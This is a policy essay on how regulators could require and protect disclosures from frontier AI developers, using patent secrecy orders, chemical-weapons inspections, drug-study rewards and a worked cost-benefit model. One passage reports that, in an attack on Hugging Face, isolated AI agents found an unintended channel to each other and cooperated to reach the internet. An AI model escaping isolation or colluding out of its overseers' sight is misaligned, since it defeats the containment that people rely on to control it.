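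The plan needs some other way to stop people from using the published methods. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum post, explains that the planners relied on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to be dangerous. Anthropic's compute figures make that harder, because smaller clusters may be enough. Someone replied that Anthropic had spoken only of most of its models, so the strongest might have used more. That is a fair correction, but the problem would grow even if every Claude model had used 10²⁶ operations. With sixfold efficiency gains each year, monitors would have to lower their threshold to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two to cover the same abilities.

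A national licence would not come with worldwide monitoring of chips. Until such monitoring exists, a requirement to publish training methods would let rivals and hostile governments use those methods without the controls that the plan depends on.

### Harm to the company and harm to the public

A developer that wants secrecy can truthfully say that disclosure would cause harm without saying who would be harmed. The developer may lose money if a rival learns what it paid for training data, but nobody is in danger. If an attacker learns about an unrepaired weakness in a safeguard, strangers may be hurt even if the developer loses no sales. Disclosing model weights can cause both kinds of harm. Disclosing an embarrassing incident after the problem has been repaired may lose the company customers, but it benefits the public.

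Companies have a reason to describe commercial harm as a security risk, because a warning about weapons persuades officials more easily than one about profits. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that genuine fear and a wish to raise investors' expectations have long existed side by side in AI companies. It traces this mixture back to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages and cited the risk of misuse. It adds that giving the US government early access can itself become a commercial advantage, since a "trusted partner" may find it easier to win government contracts.

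Open-weight models make the motive stronger. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says it could be disastrous for frontier developers' profit margins if open models stay nearly as good as closed ones at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 was therefore also a warning against a competitor's product, though that does not make it wrong. Epoch independently ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, and the US government's testing centre reached a similar conclusion. A regulator should look for this kind of outside evidence before accepting a claim about public danger from a company that would profit if the claim were accepted.

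Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That concern could be about commercial harm or safety, since faster rivals would cost Anthropic sales and a faster race might also leave everyone less time to make AI safe.

Anthropic has since shown that it can tolerate some competitive harm from disclosure. Kaplan published the company's pretraining loss curve, which tracks how well its models predict text before later training, after OpenAI had published its own. Developers rarely release such data. The curve shows how fast the models have improved but not which methods improved them. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives a snapshot of how much of Anthropic's research AI performs and how the company divides its computing. Publishing these figures may suit Anthropic, since it wants other developers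 to agree to slow down and its low compute totals make its engineers look efficient. Still, a developer that calls similar figures too sensitive to publish now has to explain why its case is different.

In the dispute over distillation, IAPS cites both lost investment incentives and military danger. Sokhansanj suggests that, before any restriction on safety grounds, the government's testing centre should check whether open-weight models already give people the same dangerous help. A licensing authority could apply the same test to redactions. A licence could also require the developer to say, for each passage it removes, whether publication would harm the company, the public or both.

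The regulator could use open-weight models to check a developer's claim that a redaction protects the public. If the developer hid a test result because it revealed a dangerous ability, and Kimi K3.1 Pro already had that ability, the redaction would protect the company more than the public. This check would not settle claims about training methods, because an open-weight model can match a result without revealing how another developer achieved it.

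## How can regulators use dangerous information without spreading it?

Patent offices normally publish inventions. But under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office must order an inventor to keep an invention secret if the head of an interested government agency decides that publishing it would harm national security. While the order lasts, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent (Federal Register, 2025). An inventor who reveals the invention can lose the right to a patent and be imprisoned for up to two years.

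The inventor has then disclosed the invention to the government without getting the exclusive right, so the Act provides for compensation instead. If the office would otherwise have granted the patent, the inventor can claim for the damage the order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the agency and the inventor can't agree on a settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. The damage is hard to prove when the order has kept the invention off the market.

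Each secrecy order lasts a year, but agencies renew most of them. FAS (2017), a scientists' group that tracks government secrecy, reported 5,784 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2017. *Your patent sucks*, a video discussion of patents, gives a more recent total of 6,543 and reports that only 18 of the orders issued in fiscal 2025 were "John Doe" orders, which cover private inventions in which the government has no stake.

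The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. It bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons, though an inventor can apply for a government award. If an invention also has civilian uses, the inventor can patent it, but the patent gives no rights over its use in a weapon.

Neither law would cover much of what frontier developers know. A secrecy order requires a patent application, and developers have good reasons not to file one for their best training methods. The weapons bar works because some devices have no use outside a bomb, whereas almost any method that makes a model better at biology or hacking also has peaceful uses.

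### What wartime secrecy prevented and what it cost

The best evidence on secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the patent office issued about 11,200, on roughly one application in 25. Between 2005 and 2015, the rate was about one in 5,000. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used government archives to identify 6,353 wartime patents that had been under these orders. At the height of the war, the orders covered more than half of new applications in the most affected fields, which included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

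Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Gross instead compared secret patents filed at different times. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention filed in 1941 could stay hidden for four years and one filed in early 1945 for less than a year. In a 2019 version of the study, described in ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), later patents cited the secret patents from 1945 15% more often than those from 1940. Patent examiners added most citations at the time, so the figure measures how many related inventions followed, not how many inventors had read the patent. Gross concludes that long secrecy deprived the country of a generation of follow-on inventions.

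Companies with a high share of secret applications were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was concentrated among small companies and those without a government research contract. Patent records can't show whether these companies stopped inventing or just stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they cut research, because large companies reacted less even though they would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

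To see whether secret inventions reached customers, Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 word stems that first appeared in the titles of wartime chemical patents. About 10% of the stems from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy appeared in a typical catalogue. Almost none of the stems from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups.

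The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or the wider literature until the war ended. But we can't infer from this what spies learned. Gross left out the atomic bomb patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945, and Soviet agents had by then obtained the bomb's design from people inside the project.

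A frontier developer that reports to a regulator in confidence would avoid most of the harm Gross found, because it could still sell its model. Safety researchers would still be harmed, because they can't build on findings that only the regulator has read.

### When the regulator leaks

A regulator that collects secrets becomes a target for hackers. A 2016 break-in at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) targeted EDGAR, the system companies use to file reports. According to the SEC (2019), a Ukrainian hacker took test files that companies had submitted to check that their filings would go through. Some of the files contained real, unpublished earnings. The SEC alleged that traders used the stolen files to trade ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

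The SEC could have avoided some of the harm by refusing test files that contained real earnings, which the tests did not require. It was also slow to respond. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, wrote in *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action* (2019) that he heard about the 2016 intrusion only in August 2017, shortly after he arrived, and that "no system can be entirely safe". A licensing law should therefore oblige the regulator to warn developers promptly of a breach, just as it obliges them to report their own incidents.

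The European Medicines Agency (EMA) contacted the affected companies while investigating a breach in December 2020. The attackers had got into one computer application, looking mainly for documents on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines, and they later posted some of what they took online, including emails. EMA found that the individual emails were authentic, but that the attackers had combined messages from different people and added their own titles in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Someone who stole a regulator's files on a frontier model could distort them in a similar way, and the regulator might be unable to correct the record without revealing more secrets.

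Regulators can also give secrets away without being hacked. The Environmental Protection Agency reportedly released the formula of a Monsanto herbicide by accident in 1982. Good documentation of that episode is scarce, but smaller leaks are better documented. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), written for Congress, describes a study commissioned by the chemical industry, which found that companies were obtaining rivals' compliance reports by hiring law firms or consultants to request them anonymously. The study also warned that a trained engineer could work out a secret process by combining facts that were harmless individually. The industry had a reason to stress these dangers because it wanted to report less, but a frontier AI regulator should still check what its public summaries reveal when read together.

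The main danger for AI is that one office would hold every developer's secrets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have a 3% chance per year of having their training methods stolen. If a regulator keeps copies of all five methods and runs the same risk, each developer's total risk nearly doubles, to 5.9%. A single theft from the regulator could also expose all five methods at once.

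### Five ways to hold less

A regulator can reduce this risk by controlling where the information is kept, who sees it and for how long. It can combine the methods below.

| Method | What it protects | What it hides from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection at the developer's premises | The regulator holds no copy that a thief could take | The evidence, and anything the inspectors missed |
| Secure reading room | Readers can't remove or copy whole documents | The documents, and how well the readers understood them |
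| Deposit with a custodian | The developer can't later alter or destroy the record | Everything, until someone with authority opens the deposit |
| Delayed publication | The information while it is most useful to rivals or attackers | Problems that people could have acted on during the delay |
| Approved researchers, with penalties | Only vetted people see the information | The raw data, and any findings that reviewers remove |

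### Inspection on the developer's premises

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a well-developed model. It has more than 190 member countries, according to BIS's *About the CWC*. Companies that handle certain chemicals must report what they do, and international inspectors can visit their plants. American companies feared that the inspectors would take trade secrets.

A trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Louisiana tested this fear. One member of the team was a Monsanto engineer who didn't know the plant and had instructions to spy. He looked around and read records for two and a half days, and learned enough to save a competitor significant development time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment called this a possible worst case, because he had no other duties and his hosts watched him less closely than they watched the rest of the team.

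The treaty lets companies limit what inspectors learn. A plant can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection, insist that inspectors analyse samples on site, and limit the analysis to whether a banned chemical is present. Similarly, an AI developer could let inspectors test on the developer's own computers whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a bank's systems. The inspectors would take away only the result, and they would not need the training recipe to get it.

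Inspectors still need a way to check that nothing has changed between visits. In another trial inspection, the company installed a locked container at the plant for sensitive drawings that the team would need again. The inspectors left with some calculations and sketches but no confidential documents. This is better than the Illinois rule, which will let developers forbid AI auditors to take notes. An auditor who has to estimate a model's rate of progress from hundreds of test scores can't do it from memory.

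The people best able to inspect a chemical plant usually come from the chemical industry and may want to return to it. Frontier AI has the same problem, and it is probably worse because so few companies train frontier models. The convention requires its staff to sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and governments can reject individual inspectors in advance. Some analysts wanted to bar inspectors from industry jobs for at least five years. Such a ban would protect secrets but make it hard to hire good AI engineers.

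By 1993, no member country or plant operator had formally accused the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, of leaking trade secrets. This is limited evidence that nothing leaked because, as the Office of Technology Assessment points out, a company often learns of a theft only when a foreign rival starts selling a similar product. The agency was also under pressure to publish more, since outsiders had little besides what it published to judge its assurances by.

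### Secure reading rooms

American courts already use secure reading rooms for software. In patent lawsuits, one side's experts often have to read the other side's source code. The federal court for northern California has a model order under which they read it in a secured room, on a computer with no network connection. They can't copy the files, though they can ask for printouts of limited portions.

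Because an expert can still remember an idea, the same model order bars people who have seen certain technical secrets from helping to write patents in the same field until two years after the case ends. A frontier licence could add a similar restriction on working for a rival developer.

Reading rooms suit documents such as security plans and safety cases. They are a poor way to examine millions of lines of activity logs unless reviewers can bring their own analysis software. Reviewers also see only what someone has put in the room, so a regulator would need the power to demand more.

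### Deposit with a custodian

Some inventions can't be fully described in writing. An inventor who finds a useful bacterium in soil can't give instructions that would let a reader find it again, so patent offices accept a living sample instead. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, one sample deposited at a recognised collection counts in every member country. The collection must keep it for at least 30 years.

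The collection supplies samples only to people the depositor has authorised and those entitled to them under the relevant patent law. In Europe, a patent applicant can require that samples go only to an independent expert until the patent is granted.

As with the bacterium, a written description of a model is no substitute for the model itself. But the theft of a dangerous model could harm anyone, whereas the theft of an ordinary soil bacterium mainly harms its owner. It would therefore be safer to deposit test records and activity logs and leave the model weights with the developer. The developer could encrypt the records before depositing them and divide the key among, for example, a judge, the regulator and an auditor, so that none of them could read the records alone.

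After an accident, investigators could open the deposit and see what the developer had known, even if the developer had gone bankrupt. But a sealed deposit gives no early warning, because nobody reads it until something has gone wrong.

### Delayed publication

Delaying publication works for facts that become less dangerous with time. A test result showing that a closed model has a dangerous ability reveals much less once anyone can download a model with the same ability, usually several months later. The exact instructions used in the test, however, may become more useful to criminals once such a model is freely available. The regulator should therefore withhold them until defenders have repaired the weakness, or permanently if they concern biological weapons.

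Patent secrecy orders show how a temporary delay can become permanent. In fiscal 2017 the patent office lifted 28 of the 5,680 orders that had been in force a year earlier. At that rate, lifting them all would take about 200 years. Two wartime applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000. Many of these orders may have been justified, but renewing one is also the easier choice for an official, who could be blamed for a harmful release but is unlikely to be blamed for a delay.

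Wartime procedure made this worse because the office imposed secrecy if any one of four reviewing agencies recommended it, but lifted it only when all four agreed. Officials overcame the problem in 1945 by reversing the default. They gave the agencies 90 days to list the inventions that should stay secret and released the rest. By the end of the year fewer than 800 orders remained, mostly on nuclear energy.

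A frontier licence could copy that approach by making information public on a fixed date unless the regulator gives specific reasons for keeping it secret. Someone other than the official who first imposed the secrecy should approve any extension.

### Approved researchers under penalty

Outside researchers can find mistakes that a regulator has missed or would prefer to ignore. The US Census Bureau lets them use secure centres to analyse confidential records about people and businesses. They swear a lifelong oath of secrecy and can face five years in prison and a $250,000 fine for disclosing the records. Staff check the results before researchers take them out of the centre.

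A similar centre for frontier AI could let researchers study incident logs and safety tests from several developers at once, which no company's own team can do. Its rules should let reviewers remove secrets but not conclusions, so that a regulator can't suppress findings that embarrass it.

The EPA requires readers of pesticide studies to sign a statement about their employer, which is a much lighter protection. It is enough when the main danger is commercial copying, but it would be reckless to rely on it for a working method of getting past a model's safeguards.

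Penalties also have limits. Most of the people charged over the EDGAR break-in were in Ukraine or Russia, where American courts could not easily reach them. The Office of Technology Assessment also warned that a country breaking the chemical weapons treaty might falsely accuse inspectors of spying to intimidate them. A developer could do the same to a researcher who found something damaging, so an independent body should decide whether to prosecute.

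### Sharing New York's reports with other states

New York will soon have to decide how widely to share what developers tell it in confidence. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November. The state's public records law will not apply to the incident reports that developers must file from January.

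In September, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to start because the office that will receive its reports is part of its Department of Financial Services. Narayan is concerned that serious risks can appear before a model reaches the public. In the July attack on Hugging Face, most of the OpenAI agents involved were copies of an unreleased model. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet.

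The proposal would help states that have no reporting law of their own, and it could start sooner than a new federal system. The added risk depends on whether other states read the reports on the platform or download them. If 50 states each kept a copy and each had a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 40%. A shared system that lets officials read reports but not copy them would be safer, though a thief could still get in with one careless official's password.

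New York's exemption from its own records law also doesn't automatically apply in Texas or Ohio. Before sending a report to another state, New York would need to know that the state could lawfully refuse a public records request for it.

The reports are a sensible place to start, because developers will send New York mostly summaries and incident accounts, not training methods or weights. The exception is an account of a weakness that the developer hasn't yet fixed. In that case, New York could immediately warn other states without describing how the attack worked, then share the full account after the fix.

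## Should the public pay for disclosure or simply require it?

If Congress can require frontier developers to disclose, it has no obvious reason to pay them for it. Market protection would raise prices for customers or stop accident victims from suing, and the public would get only what the law could have required anyway. Al Gore, then a congressman, made the same complaint about longer drug patents in a 1982 article subtitled "An Expensive and Unnecessary Giveaway", which Morten cites. Congress introduced the longer patents two years later.

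### Paying drug companies for studies they already owe

Paediatric exclusivity, the six extra months of market protection that drug companies earn by testing drugs on children, is a real case of this problem. In 2003 the legal analyst Lauren Hammer Breslow wrote that such a reward would "appear ludicrous" if Congress also required the tests. Congress required many of them that same year and kept the reward. In *FDA's Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe*, a report for Congress, Thaul (2008) calls this combination of reward and requirement an "apparent paradox".

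The reward is generous. Thaul cites a study of companies that earned it between 2002 and 2004, which found a median gain of $134.3 million, net of research costs. *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan, 2018) reports that a later study of 54 drugs also found that the rewards far exceeded the costs. The campaign group KEI (2023) accepts that the programme has produced useful data but objects to extended monopolies as an "off-budget" way to fund it. The reward has also been hard to cut. In 2007 a Senate bill would have halved it for drugs with American sales above $1 billion a year, but the final law kept the full six months.

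The requirement had a slow start. In 1979 the FDA required proper studies to support what drug labels said about children, but it let companies write instead that safety and effectiveness in children "have not been established". Most labels still lacked adequate information years later. In 1998 the agency ordered companies to test new drugs on children, but a federal court struck the order down in 2002 because Congress had never given the FDA that power. The ruling left the reward, which dates from 1997, in place.

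Once Congress gave the FDA the power to require studies, the requirement led to label changes at about the same rate as the reward. By late 2008, the FDA had credited the reward with label changes for 150 drugs in about eleven years and the requirement with changes for 76 products in under six, or roughly 14 a year each. The comparison is rough because the requirement applied mainly when a company sought approval for something new, while the reward also brought in studies of older drugs.

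The FDA has since proposed to stop rewarding studies that the law already requires. Most commenters predicted that this would lead to fewer studies, according to RAPS's *Study finds substantial revenues for cancer drugs*. Companies that collect the reward have a reason to predict this. If the prediction is right, the requirement needs better enforcement, since the law obliges companies to do these studies with or without a reward.

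### Tests that nobody has run

The best theoretical argument against simply requiring disclosure is that it gives companies less reason to test their products. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) sets this out in an economic model. In its model, compulsory disclosure is better for customers if we take what companies already know as given. But companies investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results.

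Suppose a test costs $2 million and is equally likely to produce a good or a bad result. Publishing a good result would raise the company's profit by $10 million, and publishing a bad one would lower it by $10 million. If the law makes the company publish either result, its expected gain from the test is zero, so it saves the $2 million by not testing. If the law lets it hide a bad result, it expects to gain $5 million from the test, or $3 million after paying for it, so it tests. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that customers don't treat silence as bad news. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that voluntary disclosure could leave society better off because of the extra knowledge it produces.

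For frontier AI, though, regulators most need to see the bad test results. If a voluntary scheme let developers withhold those, regulators would receive mainly reassuring ones.

The law can instead require companies to run the test as well as disclose the result. *Certified Safe* recounts how an American company in 1937 sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug, and permission to sell was enough incentive for them to run the tests.

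But officials have to know which tests to demand. Toxicity was an obvious check in 1937, whereas the right test for a new AI capability may not exist yet. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that developers are best placed to improve safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and information. They would therefore start with broad duties, such as keeping frontier models safe and secure, and have regulators closely watch how developers meet them. A broad duty can cover a test that nobody has invented, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a developer broke the law by failing to invent it.

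A reward makes more sense for that kind of work, though it need not be market protection. Unlike a period of exclusivity, a cash prize for a new way to detect dangerous behaviour would cost the public a known sum, which could reflect the discovery's value.

Liability also affects what companies choose to find out. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), a working-paper version of the same study, finds that compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. The company pays whether or not it disclosed the danger. This result applies only in part to frontier developers, because they couldn't pay for the worst accidents. Still, it is a reason not to offer immunity from lawsuits in exchange for disclosure, as the RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444 would have done, because a developer that can't be sued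 has less reason to look for dangers.

### Facts that only the developer knows about

Officials can't ask for a file if they don't know it exists. A developer that expects a reward might volunteer the file, but it might also submit an impressive filing that omits the most worrying page and still collect the reward.

Drug companies' filings suggest that penalties do more than rewards to keep disclosure honest. Morten describes the technical information in FDA files as relatively reliable and complete, whereas patents may contain incomplete, incorrect or even fraudulent data. Both kinds of document help a company win protection from competitors. But a company that misleads the FDA risks criminal prosecution, mass lawsuits and the loss of its approval, while a patent owner who includes false data typically loses the patent at most. The difference is also partly because companies file patents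 earlier.

A reward can strengthen enforcement if the regulator can take it away. When a company failed to put information about children on a drug's label, the FDA's main remedy was to declare the drug misbranded and pull it from the market, which would have hurt patients who relied on it. Suspending an AI model that hospitals and banks use every day would be similarly drastic, so officials might overlook a missing document, whereas cancelling some of the developer's market protection would be easier.

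A fine would also be easier, and the government doesn't have to reward a company before fining it. In 2007 Congress let the FDA impose fines of up to $10 million for continuing violations of certain safety and labelling duties. The EU's AI Act also relies on fines.

### Would payment prevent lawsuits?

A developer that accepts an offer can't easily complain that the government forced it to disclose. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI, in its challenge to the law, called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". That complaint would have been hard to make about a bargain xAI was free to refuse. Giving the developer a real benefit also makes it easier for the government to defend itself under takings law.

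But companies threaten more lawsuits than they file. In 2016 the medical device industry's largest lobby group threatened to sue if the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made companies publish summary results of their trials. The NIH adopted the rule anyway, and Morten reports that neither the device industry nor the drug industry sued.

The federal government has also required reports from AI developers without paying for them. In January 2024, the Commerce Department began requiring safety test results under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Republican officials and some industry groups questioned whether this was legal, but nobody had sued by July 2024 (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*). No court had struck down the requirement when President Trump, newly returned to office, ended it in January 2025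 by revoking the order behind it.

Careful drafting can remove much of the remaining legal risk. After the Ninth Circuit's climate ruling, a legislature worried about lawsuits could drop the duties most open to challenge, such as publishing predictions of risk, or require developers to send the information only to a regulator. Either would be cheaper than paying for all the disclosure.

### Moving abroad or keeping the model inside

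A developer can escape a law that covers only training by training its models in another country. A law that covers sales is harder to escape, because the developer would still need a licence to sell to Americans from abroad and could avoid that requirement only by giving up the American market.

California's training-data law is a small test of how developers react to mandatory disclosure. Even xAI kept serving Californians while it sued over the law. This is weak evidence of how developers would react to a much more demanding licence, because the law requires only short summaries and the Californian market is large.

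Internal use is a more serious problem. A developer could use its best model to build the next one and sell only weaker versions. Threatening to withhold permission to sell the best model won't make the developer disclose it if the developer doesn't plan to sell it. Offering exclusivity and immunity in return for disclosure has the same weakness, because they are worth little for a product without customers.

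A licence could cover internal use directly, as it would under several proposals, but someone would still have to catch developers that break the rule. *Certified Safe* lists unapproved use, including inside the company, as the first challenge for its own approval scheme, and it recommends better ways to track computing and stronger protection for whistleblowers. The government would need both whether or not it paid developers.

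### Two conditions for a worthwhile bargain

Let *P* be the value of the market protection to the developer, *K* its loss when others learn its secrets, and *C* the cost of complying. If it would otherwise earn a profit of π, it earns π + *P* − *K* − *C* under the bargain. It therefore accepts a voluntary bargain if:

*P* ≥ *K* + *C*

Drug companies appear to behave this way. Between 2002 and 2005, the FDA asked for 214 sets of studies in children, and companies agreed to 173, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. In the study that Thaul cites, earning the reward brought anything from a net loss to a net gain of over half a billion dollars, so a company could have good reason to refuse. The NIH is supposed to help arrange the studies that companies turn down. By March 2007, its list included 14 drugs still under patent that needed such studies, and researchers had chosen trial sites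 for only four.

The public's condition is different. Let *G* be the benefit of better oversight, *D* what the protection costs the public, *X* the expected harm if the information helps someone build or misuse a dangerous model, and *A* the cost of running the scheme. The public gains if:

*G* > *D* + *X* + *A*

The two conditions are connected, because a developer that loses more by disclosing needs a larger payment. If each dollar of protection costs the public *d* dollars, the smallest payment the developer would accept costs *d* × (*K* + *C*). A bargain can satisfy both sides only if:

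*G* > *d* × (*K* + *C*) + *X* + *A*

For an exclusive right, *d* is usually above 1, because customers pay the developer's extra profit and some people who would have bought at a lower price go without.

Under a mandatory licence with no added protection, the developer stays in the market if *M*, the profit it would lose by leaving, is larger than *K* + *C*. The public pays nothing for protection, so it gains if *G* > *X* + *A*.

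A small country has less power to require disclosure. Suppose it accounts for 5% of a developer's $3 billion profit, so that *M* is $150 million. If a public report would cost the developer $300 million, mostly because rivals everywhere could read it, the developer will leave. A country that accounts for half the profit could demand the same report and expect to get it.

*K* and *X* often rise together, because a training method that helps a rival catch up can also help a hostile government. If the public paid a developer to publish its best methods, it would therefore face both a larger payment and greater danger. If only the regulator reads them, these losses occur only if the information leaks, so a 3% chance of a leak reduces the expected values of *K* and *X* to 3% of what they would be with publication.

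A developer's willingness to disclose something doesn't show that disclosure is safe. An unrepaired weakness in a model's safeguards, for example, may be worth a great deal to a criminal but nothing to a rival, so the developer might agree to publish it for very little.

### One developer under three designs

Suppose Alder Labs, the invented developer from the worked filing, has a new model that earns a premium of $1 billion a month for three months, until rivals catch up. Suppose also that each dollar it earns from exclusivity costs the public $1.20. All figures here and below are invented.

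- **Patent-like:** Alder publishes its training methods, so rivals catch up two months sooner. In return it gets an exclusive right that delays every rival by three months.
- **Drug-like:** Alder gives its full file to the regulator and gets exclusivity over its safety data, worth two weeks of the premium. Publishing the file would cost Alder $3 billion and cause $4 billion of expected harm, but the chance of a leak is only 3%.
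- **Registration-like:** Alder publishes a standard report and may sell its model. If it refuses, it loses the whole $3 billion.

| $ billion | Patent-like | Drug-like | Registration-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection (*P*) | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loss from revealed secrets (*K*) | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Compliance cost (*C*) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Alder's gain (*P* − *K* − *C*)** | **0.9** | **0.2** | **−0.3** |
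| Oversight benefit (*G*) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Cost of protection (*D*) | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Expected harm from spread (*X*) | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Administration (*A*) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Public's gain (*G* − *D* − *X* − *A*)** | **−5.7** | **2.1** | **1.3** |

Alder would accept either voluntary bargain, and it would tolerate registration because $0.3 billion is much less than $3 billion. It prefers the patent-like design, which is the worst for the public. That design would benefit customers in one way the table leaves out, because published methods help rivals compete sooner. At the same rate of $1.20 per dollar, this benefit is worth $2.4 billion, but the public would still be $3.3 billion worse off.

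Alder's choice to disclose depends on how long the exclusive right delays rivals. If the delay were only two months, the right would be worth $2 billion, less than the $2.1 billion in costs, and Alder would keep its methods secret.

The drug-like design is best for the public only if the regulator can make good use of the file. If the regulator has too few engineers and the oversight benefit falls from $3 billion to $2 billion, the public's gain drops to $1.1 billion and registration becomes the better design. The ranking changes when the benefit falls below $2.2 billion. A short public report has the advantage that outsiders can read it even when the regulator is understaffed.

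The government could also require the full file as a condition of sale without offering exclusivity. Alder would lose $0.3 billion and stay in the market, while the public's gain would rise from $2.1 billion to $2.7 billion. Exclusivity is therefore worth granting only if it adds at least $0.6 billion to the oversight benefit, a fifth of the file's value. It might add that much if it led Alder to invent a test that no regulator would have known to request. It is unlikely to add that much for incident logs, security plans and standard test results, which a law can require by name.
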